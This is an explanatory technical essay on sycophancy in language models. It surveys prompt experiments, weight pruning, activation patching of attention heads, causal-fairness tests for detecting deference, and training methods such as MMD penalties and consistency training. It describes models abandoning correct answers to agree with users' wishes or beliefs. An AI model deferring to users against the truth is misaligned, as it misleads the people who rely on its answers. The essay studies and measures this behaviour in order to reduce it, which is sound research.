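*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tests a wider range of sources. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had answered correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. They attributed the claim to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a textbook, several sources in agreement, or a lookup tool. In other prompts, they described the source as having been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time.

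The models followed a claim more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher, as they should if they treat the claim as testimony. They followed experts and textbooks far more often than the user. But they also followed the user more often than an acquaintance, though neither offered any support for the claim. Of the differences in these prompts, this last one is the most likely to be due to pressure.

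The models followed the user about as often when only a private grader would see the answer, and the researchers checked separately that the models understood who would see it. This is good evidence that the models were not agreeing to please someone who might respond. Training could still have instilled a habit of agreeing regardless of who sees the answer.

Some of the study's other prompts contain pressure and almost no testimony, such as "I really want the answer to be" followed by a wrong option. The researchers tested two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with these prompts to see whether a later intervention would generalise. The prompts are also informative on their own, because wanting an answer to be true is not evidence that it is. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the models abandoned, with and without a system prompt telling them not to be overly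 agreeable.

| What the user offered | Llama | Llama, warned | Qwen | Qwen, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wish | 57.7 | 4.3 | 73.6 | 41.8 |
| A belief | 57.4 | 21.8 | 51.3 | 48.3 |
| A belief with a reason | 89.7 | 79.2 | 72.1 | 70.1 |

The paper interprets deference to users as a form of updating on information, but without the warning, a wish influenced these two models at least as much as a belief, even though a wish contains almost no information. The models may simply have favored whichever option the prompt mentioned. Even so, the warning reduced the effect of wishes much more than the effect of reasons, so the models could distinguish the two to some extent. The warning also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 57.0% to 35.9%.

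Blocking the user's influence while keeping a reliable source's is harder with bare beliefs, because a model that resists the user often resists other sources too. On a set of questions where the claim was sometimes right, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a reliable source's answer 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. When warnings made the frontier models defer less to the user, the models also followed reliable sources less, and the two declines had a correlation of 0.87.

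### Disabling parts of the network

The same study looked for the two branches inside Llama and Qwen. The researchers collected 512 cases in which each model had given in to the user, and estimated how much each of its billions of weights (the adjustable numbers in a network) contributed to those answers. They excluded weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, and set 1,000 of the rest to zero.

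On new questions with the same kinds of comment, Llama gave in 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size changed almost nothing. The models did about as well as before on most tests of general ability. But the changes in log-odds toward the claimed answer show that they also became less responsive to good information.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
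|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the intervention weakened useful correction by 53% and harmful deference by only 35%. In Qwen it was more selective, weakening useful correction by 25% and harmful deference by 42%.

The branches may still be separable, because the researchers did not try to protect useful correction. The examples they used to choose which weights to spare included no corrections from reliable sources. When they selected weights to suppress responses to reliable sources instead, 39% of the selected weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, so the weights for the two behaviours overlap much less than they would if both depended on exactly the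 same ones. Selecting weights for plain factual recall gave an overlap of about 1%. An intervention that targeted only the unshared weights might do better, but the paper doesn't report one.

### Tracing the opinion through attention heads

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces the influence of a user's stated opinion through the network. It studies *attention heads*, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Its method, *activation patching*, runs the model on a question with and without the user's opinion, then copies one head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If the model returns to the answer it gave without the opinion, that head carried some of the opinion's influence.

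Patching lets researchers actually carry out a nested counterfactual, in which the head behaves as though there were no opinion while the rest of the network receives one.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the opinion began to influence the final position in the prompt around layer 12, and the model selected its answer from layer 17 onward. A few early heads carried the opinion. On questions where the opinion had always misled the model, patching the four most important heads reduced agreement with it from 100% to 13.5%. The influence was more spread out in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, where patching ten heads reduced agreement to 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively.

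Eight of Llama's ten most important early heads were the same as in the original experiment in each of three variations: the user described the wrong answer without naming it, the question had no listed options, or the opinion came after the model's first answer. Only four of the ten were the same when the user merely objected, with words such as "Are you sure?", and the correlation between the heads' effects in the original and objection settings fell to 0.27. Several of the heads that mattered only for objections encoded the model's original answer and seemed to suppress it. Mistral showed a similar pattern, while Gemma changed its answer too rarely to test.

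The opinion heads and objection heads probably do not correspond exactly to testimony and pressure. An objection names no alternative, so the model can learn little from it, but it can still learn that someone disagrees. The opinion heads are probably not specific to testimony either. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on the version of Llama that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and replaced the user's opinion with the bare statement that a certain answer was right. Seven of the ten most important early heads were the same in both versions. So these heads also respond to claims that nobody in particular has made, though instruction training more than doubled the average effect of the finished model's top ten.

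This suggests that the opinion heads lie before the fork, where they carry the claim to both branches. They would then be a recanting witness inside the network, and disabling them would block testimony along with pressure. The pruning results make it likely that the model also lost the ability to accept a true correction, but Chen and colleagues did not measure this because they used only false opinions.

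### Separating the paths in practice

Developers can already separate pressure from testimony when the two use different words. They can make a model give wishes no weight, and they may be able to disable its response to "Are you sure?" without affecting its response to a stated answer. Nobody has shown that they can do this for "looks fine to me", which is both pressure and testimony. Training a model to answer identically with and without the comment doesn't solve the problem, because it blocks the influence of the testimony as well as the pressure.

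The company could instead split the comment before the model sees it. The review form could have one field for what happened when the engineer ran the patch, such as a crash, and another for her verdict, and the system could pass only the first to the model. This would leave out whatever she knows but cannot put into words, which may be a lot for an experienced engineer. Her belief may also still influence what she writes in the first field, since an engineer who trusts a patch may not mention a crash that she blames on her own machine. Recording the runs automatically would prevent this, as long as her belief didn't also affect which runs she made.

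## The conditional independences that each definition implies

Auditors who can run a model twice on the same patch can test directly whether a comment changes its answer. But auditors often have only records of what the engineer believed about each patch, what the model answered, and perhaps what later proved true. These records never show what the model would have answered if she had believed something else. Still, if her belief has no effect on the answer, certain variables in the records must be independent. Such an independence is a *signature* of the invariance. A model that lacks the signature is not invariant, provided the auditors have drawn the causal graph correctly, but a model that has it may not be invariant either.

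### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Two of these independences are themselves well-known definitions of fairness. *Demographic parity* requires the prediction Ŷ to be independent of the protected attribute Z, written Ŷ ⫫ Z. Berkeley's admissions violated it because the overall admission rate differed between men and women.

*Equalized odds* requires Ŷ ⫫ Z | Y, where Y is the true outcome. A bank satisfies it by approving men and women at equal rates among applicants who would repay, and also at equal rates among those who would default. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) explains that the prediction may depend on the attribute, but only through the outcome, so a perfect predictor always satisfies the definition.

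Applied to belief, demographic parity (A ⫫ B) means that the model approves equal shares of the patches the engineer trusts and the patches she doubts. Equalized odds (A ⫫ B | Y) requires this separately among correct patches and among faulty ones. A model that is always right satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity, because 80% of the patches she trusts are correct, compared with 20% of those she doubts. For a yes-or-no question, both definitions can hold only if the model's answers or the engineer's beliefs are unrelated to the truth.

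### How the causal graph determines the signature

Veitch and colleagues prove that counterfactual invariance implies one or the other, depending on the causal graph. Their theorem has three cases:

1. If the true answer causes the input, then f(X) ⫫ Z | Y. For example, a critic's opinion of a film shapes what she writes about it. If a program infers star ratings from reviews and the film's genre has no effect on its output, then its output should be unrelated to genre among reviews with the same true rating.
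2. If the input causes the true answer, and Z and Y may share a hidden cause but did not jointly determine which cases entered the data, then f(X) ⫫ Z. Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, so the text causes the votes. A program that predicts helpfulness without being influenced by the reviewer's mood should give cheerful and gloomy reviews the same range of scores.
3. If the input causes the true answer, and Z and Y are related only because both affected which cases entered the data, then f(X) ⫫ Z | Y. This could happen if the website displayed only reviews that were cheerful or helpful.

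The third case also requires the association between Z and Y to be "purely spurious". This means that, given Z and the part of the input that Z does not affect, the rest of the input provides no further information about Y.

The proof uses the fact that an invariant predictor depends only on the part of the input that Z does not affect. If that part is independent of Z, so is the prediction. In the second case, that part of the input and Z are unconnected, so they are independent. In the other cases, they are connected only through Y, so they are independent conditional on Y.

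Fawkes and Evans replace the three cases with a single rule. A set of variables W is a *valid adjustment set* for B and A if one can calculate the effect of an intervention on B by comparing reviews with the same W and then averaging:

P(A(b)) = Σ P(A | W = w, B = b) P(W = w),

where the sum runs over the values w. In a graph, W qualifies if it blocks every path between B and A other than the causal paths from B to A, and contains nothing downstream of those causal paths. An invariant answer then satisfies A ⫫ B | W for every valid W. The proof is a chain of equalities:

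P(A = a | w, b')
= P(A(b') = a | w, b')
= P(A(b') = a | w, b)
= P(A(b) = a | w, b)
= P(A = a | w, b).

The first and last equalities hold because the actual answer is the answer under the actual belief. The second holds because, among reviews with the same W, the engineer's belief carries no information about what the model would answer under b'. The third is the invariance itself.

### Separate evidence

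Suppose first that the engineer and the model share no evidence. She relies on the test report and her own machine, while the model relies on signs of a bug in the code. Every non-causal path between her belief B and the answer A then runs through Y, the correctness of the patch, so Y is a valid adjustment set and the signature is A ⫫ B | Y.

In the base figures, the direct translator approves 74% of patches in one group and 26% in the other, which violates demographic parity by 48 points. The gap disappears when we look at correct and faulty patches separately, because the translator approves 90% of correct patches and 10% of faulty ones in both groups.

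These figures assume that the engineer and the model make independent errors, which is unlikely if some patches are harder to judge than others. Suppose half the patches are short and half are long. The engineer is right about 95% of short patches and 65% of long ones, and the model about 98% and 82%, so their overall accuracies are still 80% and 90%. Among correct patches, the model answers "correct" for 91.5% of those she believes correct and 84% of those she believes faulty. This gap appears even though her belief has no influence on the model, because the patches she misjudges are more likely to be long, and the model does worse on long patches. Auditors would have to hold fixed Y, length, and anything else that makes a patch hard for both the engineer and the model.

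The way a company collects its records can also create a false alarm. Suppose it verifies every patch the engineer approves, but verifies those she rejects only when the model disagrees with her. Among verified correct patches, the direct translator answers "correct" for 90% of those she approved and 100% of those she rejected. Among verified faulty patches, the figures are 10% and 100%. Selecting cases partly by the model's answer created an association that does not exist among patches in general. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) describes a related problem with law-school data, which include only people who applied. If sex affects who applies, the men and women in the data may differ in ways that men and women in general do not.

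### Shared evidence

If the engineer and the model read the same test report, even an honest model can violate A ⫫ B | Y. Suppose the report is the model's only evidence and is correct for 90% of patches, and the model answers what the report indicates. The engineer agrees with the report on a random seven-eighths of patches, so she is right 80% of the time, as before. Among correct patches, the model answers "correct" for 98% of those she believes correct and 56% of those she believes faulty. The model has never seen a comment from her, and the two agree this often because they read the same report.

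The report therefore belongs in the adjustment set, and the conditional independence becomes A ⫫ B | Y, E. The honest model satisfies it because its answer does not vary once the report is fixed.

Using the wrong signature can reduce a model's accuracy. If the report is its only evidence, the model can satisfy A ⫫ B | Y only by answering "correct" equally often whatever the report indicates, which lowers its accuracy from 90% to 50%. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not allow for a common cause linking the attribute to the part of the input it does not affect, and that where there is one, their method discards more information than it needs to.

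The human simulator also passes when the report is held fixed. In this example, it gives exactly the same answers as the honest model, because the report is the best guide both to the patch and to what the engineer will think of it, so no independence could distinguish them. Giving the honest model private evidence M makes their answers differ, but the simulator still passes because its prediction of the engineer's belief does not vary once the report is fixed. Conditioning on Y alone catches this simulator, but it also flags an honest model that makes sensible use of the report, so it separates the two only if the honest model does not use the report.

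The signature is uninformative if the report determines the labeler's belief, because every model then satisfies it, including one that copies her comments. For example, if she approves every patch that passes its tests and rejects every other patch, no two reviews have the same report but different beliefs. If she departs from the report once in a hundred reviews, 10,000 records contain about 100 useful cases, which the auditors must still divide into correct and faulty patches.

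Real reports are also long and no two are identical, so auditors have to condition on a summary. If the summary records only whether the tests passed, a warning further down the report can still influence both the engineer and the model and make them seem related.

Other adjustment sets don't require knowing whether the patch is correct. One contains everything the engineer saw, E and K. Another contains everything the model saw except her comment, E and M. A company could use E and M by having two engineers comment on the same patch and running the model once with each comment. If the engineers disagree and the model's answer changes with the comment, the answer is not invariant.

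### Comments assigned at random

In a prompt experiment, the researcher chooses which comment to put in the prompt, often trying both on every question. The comment then has no causes in common with the answer, so the empty set is a valid adjustment set and the signature is A ⫫ S, or demographic parity for the stated belief. A direct translator that calls half of all patches correct will do so under either comment. The SWAY score measures departures from this independence.

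The same test gives the wrong result for comments that engineers wrote themselves. Their comments reflect their beliefs, which reflect the truth, so the direct translator would again show the 48-point difference. Auditors who apply a score from prompt experiments to ordinary logs will therefore mistake honest models for deferential ones, and the models will seem more deferential when the engineers are more accurate.

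### Beliefs that change the facts

Suppose again that an engineer ships every patch she trusts and holds back the rest, and that any faulty patch she ships brings the service down overnight. The next morning, someone asks the model whether the service stayed up. The model reads the error logs, which are right 95% of the time. The engineer's belief affects the true answer through what she ships, and we permit that path.

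The model answers "yes" on 77% of the nights after she trusted a patch and 95% of the nights after she doubted one. This difference is legitimate because the service failed on a fifth of the nights after she trusted a patch. Among nights when the service stayed up, the model answers "yes" 95% of the time in both groups, so A ⫫ B | Y holds again. It holds here because Y is a mediator and conditioning on it blocks the permitted path, whereas with separate evidence it held because Y was a common cause of her belief and the answer. If a forbidden path also affected the answer, for instance through her comment, the independence would usually fail. Auditors can compare the two groups only on nights when the service stayed up, since it never fails after she holds a patch back.

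The signature does not work for forecasts. Suppose someone asks in the evening whether the service will stay up, and the model knows whether she doubted the patch and held it back or trusted it and shipped it. If she held it back, the model always answers "yes". If she shipped it, the model has to judge the patch, and is right 90% of the time. Among nights when the service stays up, the model therefore answers "yes" 100% of the time when she doubted the patch and 90% of the time when she trusted it. Y, whether the service stays up, is a collider here because both her belief and the quality of the patch affect it. Holding Y fixed creates an association between her belief and the patch's quality, and therefore between her belief and the model's answer, which depends on its evidence about the patch.

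### Permitted testimony

If the model is allowed to use the engineer's opinion as evidence, her belief may affect its answer even when the truth and the report are held fixed. Requiring that her belief have no effect along the other paths then implies no conditional independence that auditors could look for in records.

The closest candidate is *calibration*, the third group criterion that *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) studies, alongside parity and equalized odds. For belief, it requires Y ⫫ B | A, meaning that among patches to which the model gives the same answer, the engineer's opinion does not help predict the truth. A model that gives her opinion exactly the right weight satisfies this, but one that ignores her opinion does not, because when it reports a 90% chance of a bug, the true figure is 97% if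 she agrees and 69% if she disagrees. The model that ignores her is still invariant along the forbidden paths, since models are allowed to use testimony but don't have to. Calibration is therefore a good test of how well a model uses her opinion, but invariance does not imply it.

An experiment can test whether the comment moves the answer by the right amount. Without a comment, the model's log-odds that the patch is faulty are ln 9, or about 2.20. "This looks broken" should add ln 4, or about 1.39, because the engineer is right 80% of the time, and "looks fine to me" should subtract the same amount. A larger shift means the model gives her opinion too much weight. The right shift is smaller if her opinion partly repeats evidence the model already has, and it is zero for the engineer who follows the test report except for random departures.

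To set the target, the experimenters need to know how often she is right, which requires knowing the truth about some of her patches. Even a shift of exactly ln 4 does not show that the model treated the comment as testimony, since pressure to agree could produce the same shift.

| Situation | Signature | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | A ⫫ B given Y | Some patches are harder for both the engineer and the model |
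| Shared evidence | A ⫫ B given Y and E | The condition is empty if E fixes B, and a human simulator passes |
| Comment assigned at random | A ⫫ S | Honest models fail if engineers wrote the comments themselves |
| Belief changes the fact in question, and that path is permitted | A ⫫ B given Y | Forecasts fail, because Y becomes a collider |
| Testimony permitted | None; test whether a comment shifts the log-odds by the right amount, ln 4 in the example | Pressure can produce the same shift |

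### The claim that counterfactual fairness is demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity, and they offer a proof in each direction. To get from counterfactual fairness to parity, they assume that a counterfactually fair predictor relies on background variables that are independent of the protected attribute, so its predictions are independent of the attribute too. To get from parity to counterfactual fairness, they take any predictor that satisfies parity and declare its output to be an estimate of a background variable, u. A new predictor then outputs u. Since the attribute does not affect background variables, changing it leaves u and the prediction unchanged.

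Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects the argument from parity to counterfactual fairness. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, objects that the attribute can still affect a quantity that is called a background variable. For example, the model that repeats or contradicts the engineer depending on a hidden coin flip satisfies parity. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction would treat the model's answer as a background fact about the patch, even though a different comment would have reversed that answer.

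Silva's own counterexample uses normally distributed scores. To adapt it to the patch review, suppose a company assigns beliefs to engineers at random, perhaps by showing some of them doctored reports. Each comment has a severity score, which is higher on average for engineers who doubt the patch. The model subtracts the average score for engineers with the same belief, divides by the standard deviation, and bases its answer on the result. These standardised scores have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds.

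Whether the model is invariant depends on ρ, the correlation between the score the engineer's comment would have if she trusted the patch and the score it would have if she doubted it. If her actual comment is one standard deviation above average, we would expect her comment under the other belief to be ρ standard deviations above average. If ρ = 1, the model's answer stays the same, and if ρ = 0, the two scores are unrelated. No one observes both comments, so we cannot estimate ρ even from this experiment. In the earlier example, ρ is 1 because we assumed that doubt adds exactly three lines of complaint to every comment.

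Rosenblatt and Witter say they consider a setting in which the analyst has only a predictor and may choose the causal model. Their theorem is correct in that setting, but we learn little about the predictor from it. A causal model is a claim about what would happen if something changed, and an analyst who is free to choose that claim can make almost any predictor that satisfies parity look fair.

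They also tested six predictors on the law-school data. The Level 2 predictor, which infers each student's knowledge, gave similar predictions across race and sex groups. The Level 3 predictor, which uses regression residuals, clearly did not, even though it was supposed to be counterfactually fair. A simple method that ranks people within their own group satisfied parity and had a lower error than Level 2 (0.921 against 0.936). These results suggest that counterfactual fairness is hard to achieve, but they do not show that it is the same as parity, because, as Silva replies, a predictor built on the wrong causal model may not be counterfactually fair.

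### Why belief changes the verdict

Counterfactual fairness implies parity in some graphs, including simple ones in which the attribute has no causes. Fawkes and colleagues identify the assumption behind this implication as *ignorability*, written X(z) ⫫ Z, which normally holds only in randomized trials. When the attribute is sex and the data are law school applicants, ignorability means that if the men who applied had been born female, their grades would have had the same distribution as those of the women who applied. Fawkes and colleagues doubt this because some of those men might then never have applied.

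Ignorability is much less plausible for belief. It would hold only if the patches the engineer trusts were no better than the ones she doubts, which would mean her judgment is no better than chance. The direct translator would give the same answer if her belief were different, but it still violates demographic parity because its answer and her belief both reflect the truth. Counterfactual fairness therefore does not imply demographic parity for belief, and using parity to test for counterfactual fairness would lead to rejecting the honest model.

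Anthis and Veitch show that parity is equivalent to counterfactual fairness under a type of measurement error, assuming among other things that the protected attribute has no causes in common with the other variables. In their example, race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime but not whether someone commits one. The engineer's labels are similar in that her belief affects the recorded verdict but not the correctness of the patch. However, the result does not justify parity for her labels, because her belief is right 80% of the time, while race in their example is unrelated to who commits crimes.

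Imposing parity would also make the model less accurate. Applied to belief, Rosenblatt and Witter's ranking method would approve the best half of the patches she trusts and the best half of those she doubts. Even if the model ranked every correct patch above every faulty one, it would reject three in ten of the patches she trusts, all of them correct, and approve three in ten of the patches she doubts, all of them faulty. Its accuracy would be 70%, the highest that any model satisfying parity can reach with these figures. The method would also make the answer depend on her belief, because a middling patch could rank in the bottom half of its group if she trusted it and in the top half if she doubted it.

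### Why independence puts no bound on invariance

Even the right conditional independence does not show that each answer would stay the same if the labeler's belief changed. Fawkes and Evans prove that if W is a valid adjustment set, A ⫫ B | W is equivalent to distributional invariance given W. With separate evidence, for example, A ⫫ B | Y guarantees that changing the engineer's belief about every correct patch would leave the approval rate for those patches the same, but the model might approve different ones.

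*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives a similar example from restaurant reviews. If both pleased and displeased reviewers write "wasn't" as often as "was", the word "delicious" is equally common in good and bad reviews. But replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" in any of these reviews would reverse its meaning.

Fawkes and Evans use the smallest possible case to show how large the gap can be. Suppose the engineer's belief is the only recorded cause of the model's answer, and both are binary. Once the background variables for a patch are fixed, the model follows one of four rules: always answer "faulty", always answer "correct", repeat her belief, or contradict it. Any causal model of this kind is a list of how often each rule applies.

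Let p be the share of patches that the model calls faulty, which by independence is the same under either belief. Let λ be the share for which it would answer "faulty" whatever she believed. The other shares follow:

- always "faulty": λ
- always "correct": 1 − 2p + λ
- repeat her opinion: p − λ
- contradict her opinion: p − λ

The model must repeat the labeler's belief as often as it contradicts it, or the rate at which it calls patches faulty would depend on her belief. Its answer is the same under both beliefs for patches in the first two groups, which together make up a share 1 − 2p + 2λ of all patches. If the model calls half of all patches faulty, this share is 2λ, where λ can be anything from 0 to ½.

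| λ | Always "faulty" | Always "correct" | Repeats her | Contradicts her | Answers that her belief cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| ¼ | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

All three models produce identical records. In each, the labeler answers "correct" half the time whichever belief she holds, so A ⫫ B holds exactly. Adding more variables does not change this, because we can let them vary independently of everything else, and then every further independence also holds. So no set of independences can put a lower bound on the share of answers that her belief leaves unchanged.

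The bottom row requires repeating and contradicting to balance exactly, which may seem an implausible coincidence. Anthis and Veitch exclude such cases by assuming *faithfulness*, that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. Fawkes and Evans reply that among discrete causal models that satisfy the required independences, the invariant ones have no volume. Faithfulness is reasonable for a model that nobody trained to pass the test, because a missing causal path is then a better explanation than perfect balance. It is much less reasonable if developers penalise the model for failing, since training may then produce the balance without removing the influence.

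The formula does give a bound when the model is accurate. In the case of separate evidence, suppose the auditors find that the model calls 10% of correct patches faulty under either belief. With p = 0.1, the share of answers that cannot change is 0.8 + 2λ, where λ lies between 0 and 0.1. The labeler's belief therefore makes no difference for at least 80% of correct patches. The same bound holds for faulty patches if the model approves 10% of them under either belief. A model that was right only 60% of the time could pass the same test even though its answer depended on her belief for 80% of patches.

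## Training methods that enforce invariance, and their results

Developers can train a model to satisfy a conditional independence condition, as well as test for it. They measure how far the model's answers depart from the condition and add that amount to the loss. They can also train on pairs of prompts that differ only in the stated belief, or change the data so that the stated belief no longer predicts the right answer. Training on pairs requires only a way to edit prompts, while the other two methods usually require knowing the true answers.

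### Penalising dependence

A common measure of dependence is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares two distributions P and Q. Given a class F of functions, its squared form is

MMD(P, Q) = the largest value of (E_P[f] − E_Q[f])² over all f in F.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is based on the function in a class F whose average differs most between the two distributions. If F is rich enough and every function in it has the same average under both distributions, the distributions are the same. For an answer that can only be "correct" or "faulty", a simple choice of F makes the MMD equal to the squared difference between two approval rates.

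Veitch and colleagues turn the two signatures from the last section into two penalties. Applied to belief, the *marginal* penalty compares the model's answers on patches the engineer trusts with its answers on patches she doubts. The *conditional* penalty makes this comparison separately among correct patches and among faulty ones, and adds the results. Training then minimises

loss on the labels + λ × penalty,

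where λ sets how much the penalty matters. The table gives both penalties for the running example, in which the engineer and the model have separate evidence and she always states her opinion.

| Model | Labels matched | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the engineer | 100% | 1 | 2 |
| Reports its own evidence | 74% | 0.23 | 0 |
| Is always right | 80% | 0.36 | 0 |
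| Calls every patch correct | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the loss is the share of labels that the model fails to match. Under the conditional penalty, the copying model has a total of 2λ and the model that reports its own evidence has 0.26, so copying has the higher total once λ exceeds 0.13. The marginal penalty is less helpful because it is larger for the infallible model than for the fallible one, and once λ is above about 1, the model that calls every patch correct has a lower total than both.

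The conditional penalty also makes the engineer's mistakes much less harmful. If A ⫫ B | Y holds exactly, a right answer matches her label 80% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time, so a model with accuracy a matches a share 0.2 + 0.6a of her labels. This share rises with accuracy, so the model matches the most labels by answering correctly, even though a fifth of the labels are wrong.

But developers can compute this penalty only if they know which patches are correct. If they knew this for every patch, they could train on the truth and ignore her labels. The penalty is most useful when they have verified a small sample, because they can apply it there and use her labels for everything else. However, small samples make the penalty noisy. Veitch and colleagues compute it on each small batch of training examples, and a batch of 32 verified patches would contain only about three correct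 patches that she doubted.

### Early tests on product reviews

Veitch and colleagues tried both penalties in 2021 on BERT, an early language model that is tiny by current standards. In one test, they flipped a coin for each Amazon clothing review and, depending on the result, altered common words with a meaningless tag, so that "the" became "thexxxxx". They then selected reviews so that the tag predicted the star rating. The rating causes the text, so the conditional penalty is the one that matches the causal graph. After training, they reversed the tag in each review and counted how often the predicted label changed. It changed in 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty and in 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. Making the marginal penalty strong enough to stabilise the predicted probabilities greatly reduced accuracy.

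Another experiment used reviews without artificial tags. The model predicted whether a product belonged to the "Clothing" category, and its predictions were not supposed to depend on the review's sentiment. The test swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The conditional penalty made the predictions less sensitive to these swaps, but the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than using no penalty, so enforcing the wrong independence condition can make a model less invariant.

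The matching penalties helped most when the association changed after training. In one experiment, positive reviews tended to be unhelpful in the training data but helpful in some of the test data. Without a penalty, the model did worse than chance on the test data where this reversal was strongest. With the matching penalty, it was somewhat less accurate on data like the training data and more accurate elsewhere. A company that trains on one engineer's patches and deploys the model to a less reliable engineer would want this tradeoff. But too strong a conditional penalty made the model give the same answer to every question on a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another.

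### Penalties on reward models

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the idea to the training of chatbots. Developers often show labelers two responses, record which one they prefer, and train a *reward model* to give the preferred response a higher score. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the standard formula for the probability that a labeler prefers the first response is

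exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. If labelers prefer responses that agree with them, the reward model learns to give those responses higher scores, and the chatbot learns to agree.

Wang and colleagues add a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty so that responses with and without some unwanted feature receive similar scores. The unconditional version compares all the responses together, while the conditional version compares them separately within the preferred and rejected groups.

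To test this on sycophancy, they gave Llama-3 8B questions in which the user suggested an answer but expressed doubt. In the training data, they began the preferred response with "Yes, you are right." 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. After training, they sampled 50 responses to each test question and reported the share of questions for which all 50 contained the phrase. That share was 92.7% with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

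The improvement may be much smaller than it looks, because a question isn't counted if even one response omits the phrase. If every response had the same probability of containing the phrase, 92.7% would correspond to a rate of 99.85% per response, and 19.8% to a rate of 96.8%. The real rates probably vary between questions, so the actual reduction could be larger, but we can't tell from these figures.

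The test also provides little evidence about false beliefs, because the user's suggestion was always correct and "Yes, you are right." was therefore always true. The penalty weakened the link between a stock phrase and a high reward, which is different from the link between the user's belief and the model's claim. A chatbot could stop opening with the phrase and still endorse every faulty patch that the engineer likes.

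The penalties had inconsistent side effects on accuracy. In another experiment, all the positive film reviews in the training data mentioned a particular concept, such as music. The conditional penalty reduced the model's reliance on the concept the most, but it lowered accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept from 72–76% to 56–61%. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy on those reviews to 86–89%. On restaurant reviews, both penalties raised accuracy to 97% or more.

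### Training on pairs of prompts

Developers who can edit prompts can train for invariance without relying on a statistical signature. In *consistency training*, they add a user's opinion to a question to make a counterfactual pair, then train the model to respond the same way to both prompts. This directly targets total-effect invariance to the stated belief.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare two versions. *Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, works on the model's output:

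1. Give the model the question without an opinion and save its response.
2. Add an opinion to the question.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the saved response to the new prompt.

In the patch example, the saved response might be "this patch is faulty", and the new prompt would contain "looks fine to me". The training target is the saved response, so nobody has to know whether the patch is actually faulty.

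*Activation consistency training* (ACT) works on the network's internal activations. Let h(t, l) be the activation at word position t and layer l when the prompt contains the opinion, and h₀(t, l) the original model's activation when it doesn't. ACT minimises the average of

‖h(t, l) − h₀(t, l)‖²

over all layers and over the positions at the end of the prompt where both versions have the same text. To check that matching the activations would help, Irpan and colleagues first ran an experiment without any training on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. When they copied the activations from the prompt without an opinion into the run with one, the model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying a single layer achieved only 65%. ACT tries to make the network produce such activations by itself.

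The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user suggested, and its accuracy on the same MMLU questions without a suggestion. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Avoided, untrained | Avoided, BCT | Avoided, ACT | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, BCT | Accuracy, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
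| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

Both methods clearly improved the Gemma models' resistance, with little or no loss of accuracy except for ACT on the smallest one. Gemini, the strongest model tested, deferred least to begin with and improved least. BCT raised its resistance by 3.2 points and lowered its accuracy by 1.2. ACT lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points and raised its resistance by 0.7, which is within the margin of error, so there is no good evidence that ACT worked on Gemini.

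Training on outdated target responses can reduce a model's accuracy. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. They also used direct preference optimization to teach models to prefer the response they gave without the opinion over the one they gave with it. This was the most effective method for the smallest Gemma, but it backfired on Gemini, which avoided the suggested answer only 73.0% of the time.

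### Training on the model's own responses

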